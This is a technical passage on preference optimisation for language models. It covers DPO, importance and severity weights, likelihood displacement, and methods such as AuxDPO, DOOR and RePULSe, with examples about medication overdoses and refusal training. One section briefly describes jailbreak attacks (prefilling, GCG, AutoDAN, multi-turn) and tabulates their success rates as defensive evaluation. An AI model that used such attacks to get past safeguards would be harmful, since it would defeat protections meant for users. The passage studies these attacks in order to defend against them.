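Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, networks with a heavy weight on dogs classified more of the doubtful images as dogs, as expected. By the end, the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

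The networks also usually gave individual images the same labels. On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78 per cent of models that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 82 per cent comes from majority votes over nine runs. Still, changing the weights seems to have made about as little difference as changing the random starting point.

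The effect also faded in a language model, but slowly. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT judged to match took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved part of the effect of weighting, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class changed the trained network noticeably, even though weighting the loss hardly did. This is a reason to collect more pairs about doses rather than put a large weight on a few.

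### Why they fade

The logistic loss never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every example correctly, it can always lower the loss by scaling up its scores, so the margins keep growing. At large margins, giving a pair a weight of 100 has about the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from its margin. If a severe pair with that weight and an ordinary pair pull the same parameters in opposite directions, their gradients balance when the severe pair's margin is 4.6 larger. That difference more than doubles a margin of 3 but adds less than 5 per cent to a margin of 100.

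*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a version of this for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent converges to the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, whatever the weights. The weights affect only how quickly it gets there. The upper bound on its distance from that final boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the bound reached after 1,000 steps can take a million steps. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights help determine the final solution.

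The fading also depends on the shape of the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced it to losses that shrink exponentially as the margin grows. They used a loss that shrinks more slowly at large margins, such as 1/m. The push on a pair with weight w is then w/m², so a pair with weight 100 gets the same push as a pair with weight 1 when its margin is ten times as large, however long training continues. On two image datasets, with networks that fitted all their training data, the weighted version of this loss achieved up to 9 per cent higher test accuracy than the weighted version of the usual loss. Using this loss in DPO would mean giving up the Bradley-Terry model, because the loss would no longer be the negative logarithm of that model's probability.

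Wang and colleagues also report that the effect of adding constants to a classifier's scores fades as the effect of weights does, which suggests that the effect of offsets would too. Multiplying the scores, however, has a lasting effect. HSA-DPO's severity score is such a multiplier, but it requires a smaller change for a more severe error.

### Stopping early

Even if weights don't change the model that training eventually reaches, they can change the model a developer gets by stopping early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two common digits and 10 of each of two rare ones. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare digits by step 150, but it didn't begin to distinguish the two rare digits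 until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

They explain this using a simplified model with a squared loss and two trainable layers. In that model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the training labels. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the network takes about √R times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. Weighting each example by one over the square root of its class's frequency makes these times equal. The final solution is the same with or without weights.

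If preference pairs behaved like these classes, a dataset with 10 dose pairs and 990 style pairs would have an R of 99, and the model would take roughly ten times as long to learn about doses as about style. A weight of about 10 would remove the delay and add much less noise than a weight of 100.

### What carries over to DPO

DPO uses the logistic loss (*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026), so the effect of pair weights should eventually fade if the policy can fit every pair. But a DPO run usually makes only one pass through the data, whereas the effect in BERT took over 100 passes to settle. Pair weights will therefore probably still matter at the end of a typical run, mainly by determining which pairs the policy has learned by then.

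This is inferred from results on classifiers rather than DPO. Developers could check it by running the direct test described earlier, with and without weights, for one, three and ten passes.

Weights may also have a more lasting effect in DPO than in a classifier, because a language model samples its responses. A classifier's decision depends only on which score is higher, so a lead of 4.6 stops mattering once the scores are large. When responses are sampled, the size of the margin matters too. At a β of 0.1, a lead of 4.6 is 46 nats of relative log-probability, and it is still 46 nats when every other margin has grown. MMedPO's much milder weights, which range from 0.75 to 1.25, would produce a lead of at most 0.5.

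### Labels that conflict

Weights have a permanent effect when the labels contradict each other. Suppose response A beats response B in a share p of comparisons. Each win for A has a weight of w₁ and each loss has a weight of w₂. The average loss is

−p w₁ log σ(m) − (1 − p) w₂ log σ(−m)

where m is A's implicit reward minus B's. The slope of this loss is zero when

p w₁ σ(−m) = (1 − p) w₂ σ(m)

Since σ(m)/σ(−m) = exp(m), the best margin is

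m = log( p w₁ / ((1 − p) w₂) ) = log( p / (1 − p) ) + log( w₁ / w₂ )

If the labels split evenly and the weights are 10 and 1, the best margin is log(10), or about 2.3. Further training brings the margin closer to 2.3 instead of increasing it indefinitely. If w₁ and w₂ are equal, they cancel, as in the earlier example of the 100 votes on the overdose.

| Share of labels favouring A | Equal weights | 10 to 1 for A | 100 to 1 for A |
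|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

With the 10 to 1 weights in the top row, the policy learns to favour A if more than one label in 11 favours it. That is sensible if B, when wrong, really would do ten times as much harm as A. But if A is a refusal and B is a useful answer with an inflated severity score, the policy learns to refuse even though nine in ten labellers wanted the answer.

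This result requires conflicting labels on the same two responses, because the model then has to fit all of them with one margin. Conflicting labels on similar examples may not be enough. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5 per cent of their cat and dog photographs the wrong label, the weights still had little lasting effect, because the network could learn each wrong label individually. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a large model could also learn each wrong label if it trained for long enough.

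### Keeping both directions of a pair

A developer can create the conflict on purpose. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, train on each pair in both directions, once with the better solution as the winner and once with the worse one. The reversed copy has a weight of 1. The correct copy has a weight of 1 + λg, where g is the difference in reward divided by the average difference in the batch, and λ sets the strength of the weighting. The loss on a pair is

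−(1 + λg) log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

and the formula for conflicting labels gives a best margin of log(1 + λg). In this method, m is a scaled difference in log-probability with no reference model. With λ = 0.5, the best margin is 0.005 for a near-tie with g = 0.01, 0.41 for an average difference and 1.8 for a difference ten times the average. The reversed copy stops the margin from growing without limit, so the effect of the weight doesn't fade.

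Zhang and colleagues tested pair weights on routing and knapsack problems, not on language models. One of these, the orienteering problem, asks for a route that collects as many prizes as possible within a travel limit. At 100 locations, the weighted method collected 33.29, barely more than the 33.26 from preference training without weights. At 500 locations, with no further training, the weighted method collected 74.9, the unweighted method 35.7 and a specialised solver 81.1. But in a variant with random prizes, where lower scores are better, the unweighted method was slightly ahead at 500 locations, scoring 16.56 against 16.60 for the weighted method.

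These comparisons introduced the reversed copies and the weights at the same time, so the weights don't account for all of the gains. Also, a computer can calculate the value of a route exactly, which nobody can do for the harm from a medical answer.

The same technique would be easy to add to DPO. Each pair would get a reversed copy, and the original would have a weight of 1 plus its severity. The best margin would then be log(2), or 0.7, for the clumsy sentence and log(101), or 4.6, for the overdose. The severe error would have the larger margin however long training lasted, as an offset is also meant to ensure.

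### When the policy cannot fit every pair

The derivation of DPO assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. A real network has a limited number of parameters, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what DPO does when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of the parameters gives implicit rewards that match the true ones.

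They prove that DPO, given labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, chooses the policy that minimises

Σ n × KL( true preference probability ‖ policy's preference probability )

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses and n is the number of times a pair was compared. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true rewards onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy can produce. If the true rewards are in that set, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. If they are not, DPO has to accept errors somewhere, and it accepts the smallest errors on the pairs with the largest counts.

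Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The responses' probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely than response 3. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability one third and the mean reward is 1.

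Labellers prefer response 2 to response 1 in 73 per cent of comparisons, response 2 to response 3 in 88 per cent and response 1 to response 3 in 73 per cent. Comparisons between 1 and 3 push θ up, and the others push it down. Suppose there are 50 comparisons between 1 and 3 and 5 of each other kind. With β at 1, the initial push upwards is 50 × (0.73 − 0.5), or about 11.6, against 4.2 downwards. θ rises to 0.40, and the policy now favours response 1, although response 2 is the best. With 10 comparisons of each kind, the initial pushes are 2.3 upwards and 8.4 downwards, and θ falls to −0.43.

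| Comparisons of 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3 | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |

More labels in the same proportions would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the labels match the true probabilities exactly. RLHF with the same limited policy would have raised the mean reward if its reward model had learned the true rewards. Balancing the counts does not reliably raise the mean reward. When Gopalan and colleagues started from θ = 2, DPO with balanced counts lowered it from 0.89 to 0.86.

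A pair weight multiplies a pair's loss just as a count does, so severity weights could cause the same reversal. Suppose response 3 is the overdose, and every comparison involving it has a weight of 10. With 5 comparisons of each kind, the weighted counts are 5, 50 and 50, and the same calculation gives a mean reward of 1.13. Response 2 is still ahead, because the weight also strengthens its wins over the overdose.

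Suppose the dataset contains only one comparison between response 2 and the overdose, and 5 of every other kind. Without weights, the mean reward is 1.09. With them, the weighted counts are 5, 10 and 50, and the mean reward falls to 0.92, below its starting value. The overdose's probability stays at about 0.33 either way, so the weights make the policy worse and hardly any safer. Real datasets often have few or no comparisons between some responses. Gopalan and colleagues note that public preference datasets compare each response with only one other, so an overdose may be paired with a mediocre answer and never with the best one.

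A one-parameter policy exaggerates the problem. A large language model has far more parameters than a dataset has pairs, so it may be able to fit every pair, as the networks that Byrd and Lipton studied did. But pairs can still compete during a short run, as they did in the run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked. A developer who adds severity weights should therefore check that ordinary answers have not become worse.

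### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It gives every response in the dataset an adjustable correction δ and trains the corrections along with the policy, using the loss

−log σ( m + δ_chosen − δ_rejected )

Without a restriction, the corrections could fit all the labels and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only corrections that would not change the policy RLHF produces. Close to the reference model, the direction in which RLHF moves the parameters depends on an average over the reference model's responses. The quantity averaged is each response's reward multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. If this average is zero when the corrections take the place of the rewards, adding them to the rewards does not change the RLHF policy.

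In the three-response example, the gradients at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, so the restriction is that responses 1 and 2 must have the same correction. The true rewards then split into a part the policy can produce and a part it can ignore:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The first part corresponds to θ = −0.5. AuxDPO reaches this value with the unbalanced counts of 5, 5 and 50, and the mean reward rises to 1.20. The theory guarantees such a result only when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference model.

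In a large model with many more parameters than responses, the only corrections that satisfy the restriction exactly will usually be zero, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation instead penalises violations within each batch and keeps the corrections from shrinking to zero. AuxDPO's results on language models therefore come from a looser method than the one in the theory.

Gopalan and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, which cover academic and professional knowledge.

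| | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Health | 41.8% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

A gain of 12 points over DPO is surprisingly large for training on general chat preferences, and a replication by another team would make it more convincing. None of the experiments used severity weights or counted severe errors.

AuxDPO would also cancel the effect of most severity weights if it worked as the theory describes. Once the policy and the corrections together match every preference probability, each term in the sum is zero, so multiplying a term by 100 changes nothing. This would protect a developer from the reversal in the example, but also remove the extra influence the weights were meant to give the overdose pair. Weights that differ between wins and losses would still have an effect, because they change the preference probabilities that the policy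 is trained to match.

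## Whether a wider margin makes severe errors rarer

A weight or an offset could work as intended, giving the overdose pair a much wider margin than the clumsy-sentence pair, and still leave a hospital no safer. A margin only compares two responses with each other. A nurse cares about how often the model gives a wrong dose, and the model can give countless answers that appear in no training pair.

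### A better ratio and a worse model

Take a prompt with three possible responses, of which only two are in the training data.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Third response | Log-ratio of chosen to rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| After training | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 2.3 |

The log-ratio has improved by 2.3. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.23, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.585. The run went well by DPO's measure, although the chosen response is half as likely as before.

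Whether patients are safer depends on how harmful the third response is. Suppose the rejected response is an overdose with a harm score of 100. If the third response is another correct answer, the expected harm falls from 20 to 1. If it is a different but equally dangerous overdose, the expected harm rises from 80 to 90. The expected harm stays the same if the third response has a harm score of about 66.

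Some of this would happen even if the chosen response had not lost probability. If training did nothing except cut the rejected response from 20 to 1 per cent, the other two would share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had, so the third response would gain 14 percentage points and the chosen one 5.

### Likelihood displacement

The fall in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement, and it is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied where the lost probability goes. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

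Their simplest experiments used prompts that stated an opinion, and the model responded with one token indicating whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
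|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers were opposites, the probability went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes", but when they meant nearly the same thing, it often went to an answer with the opposite meaning. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", for example, made it more likely to answer "Yes". If one prompt and one token are enough to cause displacement, it cannot require small models, long responses or competition between training examples, which other researchers had blamed. The reversal that Gopalan and colleagues traced to unequal pair counts, by contrast, requires several comparisons.

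This happens because a model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of two vectors, one for the text so far (the hidden embedding) and one for the token. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, as a simplification, that each token's vector is a single number, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for the more emphatic "Never". If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which points towards "Yes". Adding 0.5 to the text's vector raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5, lowers "No" by 0.5 and lowers "Never" by 0.75. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but both have fallen relative to "Yes".

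For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_chosen · H_rejected − H_chosen · H_chosen

Here H is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in a response. The score is positive when the rejected response's H extends further in the direction of the chosen response's H than the chosen H does, much as "Never" lay beyond "No".

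To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of displacement exactly for every model. Training on high-scoring pairs made the chosen responses much less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. So the spelling of "5 mg" and "50 mg" doesn't show whether they make a risky pair, but one pass of the model over the data would.

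### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same thing happened in a realistic safety run. Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model marked which responses were refusals. The preference labels favoured refusals over non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. Razin and colleagues then trained the models with DPO solely to make them refuse.

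Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals. Those pairs resemble the preference for "No" over "Never", and training on them shifted probability towards compliant responses.

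Filtering the data fixed the problem. When the researchers kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose above its starting level. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on either type alone also lowered the refusal rate.

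### Heavier weights and larger offsets

A formula from Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, shows how severity weighting could make displacement worse. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. After one small step of DPO with learning rate η, the chosen response's probability changes by

η β σ(−m) π(chosen | x) [ g_c · g_c − g_c · g_r ]

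The chosen response becomes more likely if the bracket is positive and less likely if it is negative, which happens when the two gradients are similar enough for g_c · g_r to exceed g_c · g_c. A pair weight multiplies the whole expression, and an offset Δ replaces σ(−m) with σ(Δ − m). Neither changes the sign of the bracket, so a weight of 100 makes the rise or fall at the first step 100 times as large.

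An offset has little effect at first but requires a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses by the end. Suppose g_c · g_c = 1, g_c · g_r = 1.2 and g_r · g_r = 2. For every 0.2 nats the chosen response loses, the rejected one loses 0.8 and the gap widens by 0.6. Plain DPO needs the gap to widen by 10 nats for a margin of 1 at β = 0.1. If these values stayed constant, the chosen response would lose 3.3 nats in the process and fall to 1/28 of its original probability. An offset of 3 raises the requirement to 40 nats, and the chosen response would lose 13.3 nats, which divides its probability by more than 600,000. In a real run the values would change long before then, but a wider margin can still let displacement do more damage.

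Jian and colleagues also argue that when the chosen response loses probability, most of that probability goes to whichever response was already likeliest. In one test they asked a small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and trained it to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, leaving the likeliest wrong answer out of the pairs. The correct answers became likelier and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted wrong answer also became likelier.

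Other pairs can also interfere. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single DPO step has the expected effect on its own pair but also raises the probability of similar responses to other prompts. With many pairs, these effects conflict. In a medical dataset, 5 mg may be the right dose of one drug and a dangerous dose of another, and large weights on the pairs for both drugs would make the conflict stronger.

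Severity weights might also reduce displacement. In the refusal experiment, most of the displacement came from pairs whose two responses were equally safe. A weight based on the difference in severity would have nearly eliminated the influence of those pairs, as the CHES filter did. The overdose pair is the worrying case, because two answers may differ by only one digit and still deserve the largest weight in the dataset.

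Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Cherednichenko and Klypa saw displacement under SafeDPO, but they did not vary the size of its offset. A controlled test would change only the weight or the offset and record the chosen response's probability each time.

### Perfect margins and unchanged answers

A good margin can also coincide with bad behaviour for reasons other than displacement. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. In the most instructive attempt, each pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer from the model itself. Training ended with a margin of 1.03 and almost every pair ranked correctly, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

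Here the chosen response did become more likely. Its implicit reward rose by 0.85, which at a β of 0.1 is 8.5 nats, or a factor of nearly 5,000. But a particular refusal of several dozen tokens can start with such a low probability that a 5,000-fold increase makes no visible difference. With 16 prompts, a true refusal rate as high as 17 per cent would still produce no refusals about one time in 20. Even a 17 per cent rate, though, is far below what a near-perfect training score suggests.

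Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, found a similar mismatch on two 7-billion-parameter models. They split 20,000 pairs in half by how evenly the model seemed to understand the two responses. The uneven half produced wider margins in training but less safe models than the even half did. On Mistral-7B, the share of safe answers was slightly lower with the uneven half, by 1.3 points on one benchmark and 4 points on another.

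### Near-certain preferences

When every label on a pair agrees, a wider margin always lowers the plain DPO loss, so training can go on changing the model long after it has learned the lesson. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a finite target instead. Its loss is

(h − 1/(2κ))²

where h is the margin divided by β, in nats, and κ sets the target. With κ = 0.05 the target is 10 nats, and the loss pushes back if the gap grows beyond that.

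The cap also makes the gap depend less on how strongly labellers agree. If a share p of labels favour the chosen response, IPO's best gap is (2p − 1)/(2κ). With the same κ, 99 per cent agreement about the overdose gives 9.8 nats and 60 per cent agreement about the clumsy sentence gives 2. With β = 0.1, DPO's best gaps would be 46 and 4. The ratio between the two gaps is therefore about 11 to 1 under DPO but less than 5 to 1 under IPO. A developer could restore the difference by giving severe pairs a larger target, which is close to what Whitfill and Slocum did with prices.

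In Cherednichenko and Klypa's comparison, IPO kept models helpful and seldom made them refuse harmless requests, but improved safety only marginally. IPO also doesn't prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their single-token experiments with IPO, because capping the gap between two responses doesn't constrain the probability of either one.

### Length and over-optimisation

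DPO sums log-probabilities over the tokens in a response. A change of 0.02 nats per token shifts the log-probability of a 500-token answer by 10 nats and that of a 50-token answer by only 1, so the margin is easier to widen through a long response. If labellers also tend to prefer longer answers, the model can learn length instead of quality. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as particularly prone to length bias and to overfitting noisy labels, and attributes this to the lack of a separate reward model to smooth the signal.

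Length affects severe errors mostly through displacement. Razin and colleagues noticed that in pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. A short refusal paired with a detailed harmful answer fits that description. Dividing by length, as the Apertus developers did in one stage, removes the advantage of long responses.

Over-optimisation means pursuing the training objective so far that the model's answers get worse. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Llama-3.1 with DPO at several values of β, its answers became much worse at β = 0.01. A large offset could cause over-optimisation only on severe pairs. At β = 0.1, an offset of 3 requires as large a change on a severe pair as plain DPO with β = 0.025 requires on every pair.

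### Errors missing from the pairs

A severity score can only apply to an error that is in the data. If the dose pairs all concern tenfold overdoses, training on them does not directly teach the model to mention a dangerous drug interaction, whatever their weight. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions of roughly that kind.

In *OOD-MMSafe*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap in models that answer questions about images. Their benchmark has 455 innocent-sounding questions that are hazardous only in the pictured setting. They also rewrote the questions to make the user's harmful intent explicit. They trained several models with DPO on an existing safety dataset, BeaverTails-V, and counted how often each failed to identify the risk.

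For LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO reduced failures by 38.9 percentage points when the intent was explicit but by only 14.1 when the danger lay in the consequences. Since the model had failed on 92.3 per cent of the latter before training, it still missed more than three quarters of them. On the newer Qwen3-VL-4B, DPO made matters worse. Failures on hidden consequences rose from 67.5 to 78.7 per cent with BeaverTails-V and to 69.0 per cent with a second dataset, according to the paper's results table. (Its text attributes the smaller rise to BeaverTails-V.)

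Adding a written safety policy to the prompt cut Qwen3-VL-4B's failures to 16.7 per cent, so the model was able to recognise these dangers. DPO seems to have taught it mainly about format, since punctuation marks made up 56.1 per cent of the tokens whose probabilities changed most.

### Supporting the chosen response

The most obvious remedy for displacement is to add a term that rewards the chosen response's own probability:

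−log σ(m) − λ log π(chosen | x)

Adding a likelihood term on a good response is as old as DPO. Liu and colleagues describe SLiC-HF, a method from the same period, which combines such a term with a ranking loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a likelihood term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but filtering the pairs raised it further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a likelihood term largely suppressed the decline in a length-normalised version of DPO, but includes no comparison run without the term.

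A severity weight can make this remedy too weak. With the gradient values used above and β = 0.1, plain DPO initially pushes the chosen response's log-probability down at a rate of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, so any λ above 0.01 keeps it from falling. With a weight of 100 on the DPO term, λ would have to exceed 1. An offset of 4.6 eventually has much the same effect as that weight, but at the start λ would have to exceed only 0.02. Developers who use large weights can avoid this problem by multiplying the likelihood term by the same weight.

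Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, go further and drop the comparison between the two responses. Their loss, DOOR, has one term for each:

−log π(safe | x, start of harmful) − (2/β) log σ( −β log( π(harmful | x) / π_ref(harmful | x) ) )

The first term uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to refuse even when the prompt is followed by the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The second term makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model. Since each term depends on only one of the two responses, the model can't minimise the loss by making both less likely.

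The researchers tested the result with several attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for wording that gets past the model's safeguards, and multi-turn attacks work up to a harmful request over the course of a conversation. The table gives success rates against Llama-3-8B.

| | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
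|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| DOOR with token weights | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone accounts for most of DOOR's advantage over DPO against prefilling attacks. The researchers also found that, after a harmful opening, DPO made safe tokens less probable than they were in the original model, so displacement occurred where it does most harm. Multi-turn attacks still worked almost half the time, perhaps because the training data had no long conversations. The two-part loss would suit severity weighting, because a weight on the second term would directly strengthen the penalty on the dangerous response while the first term kept a good response probable.

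### Balancing the two responses

Balanced DPO keeps the comparison but adjusts the influence of each side. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate how well a model understands a response by how much less uncertain its token predictions become once it sees the prompt. They call this quantity mutual information, I, and multiply the two implicit rewards by

λ_chosen = 2 I_rejected^α / (I_chosen^α + I_rejected^α)

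λ_rejected = 2 I_chosen^α / (I_chosen^α + I_rejected^α)

With α = 1.5, the value used in the experiments, a chosen response with twice the mutual information of the rejected one has a factor of 0.52, and the rejected one has a factor of 1.48. The response with higher mutual information therefore has less influence, which is meant to stop the model from memorising it. A further scaling factor keeps the overall strength of each update the same as in plain DPO.

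On Qwen2-7B, the share of safe answers to the harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark was 80.5 per cent before training, 84.0 after DPO and 92.0 after Balanced DPO. Balanced DPO therefore gave half as many unsafe answers as DPO. Each component alone did much less, reaching 85.3 per cent with the factors and 86.6 with the scaling. Balanced DPO's gain over DPO was 6.8 points on Vicuna-7B and 3.2 on Mistral-7B. StrongReject measures answers rather than margins, but it counts a mildly unsafe answer the same as a catastrophic one.

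*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons, which is reason for some scepticism about any one variant. Like HSA-DPO, Balanced DPO scales the two sides unequally, so the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel.

### Fresh pairs and online reinforcement learning

On-policy data could expose a response that has gained displaced probability. If the third response in the opening example rises to 89 per cent, the next round of sampling will almost certainly produce it, and a judge can reject it if it is dangerous. A fixed dataset would never reveal the problem. On-policy data also improved general quality in the Apertus experiments.

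But fresh pairs do not guarantee improvement. The pairs that lowered Llama's refusal rate were on-policy, and so were the ones that left the Portuguese model's answers unchanged. Displacement did not occur when Razin and colleagues instead used human-labelled responses from a range of other models. Two samples from one model tend to resemble each other, and this similarity causes displacement. A developer who samples fresh pairs should therefore still filter out near-duplicates, and should sample again after training instead of stopping after one round.

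Online reinforcement learning samples new responses throughout training, and its objective depends on how often the policy gives each response. It raises the probability of a sampled answer that scores above average and lowers that of one that scores below, whether or not the answer ever appeared in a preference pair. In 2024 researchers found that PPO, an online method, outperformed DPO. According to *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025), they blamed DPO's fixed data, since repeated rounds of DPO on new responses narrowed the gap. PPO still did clearly better on programming problems. *Response-Level Rewards* attributes that lead to PPO's better use of information about individual tokens.

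More recent comparisons don't settle the question for severe errors. A fair comparison has to tune each method and hold the distance from the reference model, measured as KL divergence, constant. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) does this for DPO, PPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. It searches over settings on two datasets and measures the gain in average reward at each KL divergence. An error in one answer in 1,000 barely changes that average.

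Wen and colleagues do count failures. A GRPO-style method with a reward for the whole answer cut Qwen3-VL-4B's failure rate on hidden consequences to 28.0 per cent, and adding token-level rewards based on a written safety policy cut it to 5.7 per cent. The DPO runs left it at 69.0 and 78.7 per cent. However, the reinforcement learning runs also trained on 1,583 examples made by the same process as the benchmark, and the DPO runs did not. Better coverage of the kinds of cases in the benchmark might explain much of the difference.

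### Sampling bad answers on purpose

Online reinforcement learning also has a weakness with rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 contains an overdose, a batch of 64 answers has about a 6 per cent chance of including one. Once the rate has fallen to one in 100,000, an overdose appears in about one batch in 1,600, so the direct training pressure against overdoses weakens as they become rarer.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, counter this by training a second model to find the bad answers. Their method, RePULSe, defines a target distribution

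target(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) exp( −b r(x, y) )

where r is the reward and b is a positive constant. Suppose an overdose has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of −5, while all the other answers have a reward of 5. With b = 1, the overdose makes up about 96 per cent of the target distribution. The second model learns to imitate this target as the policy changes. At each step, the policy gets an ordinary reinforcement learning update on its own samples, plus an update that directly lowers the probability of the bad answers.

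In a toy experiment, a small model completed the words "This man is a" with two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the total probability of offensive completions exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it with almost no loss in average reward.

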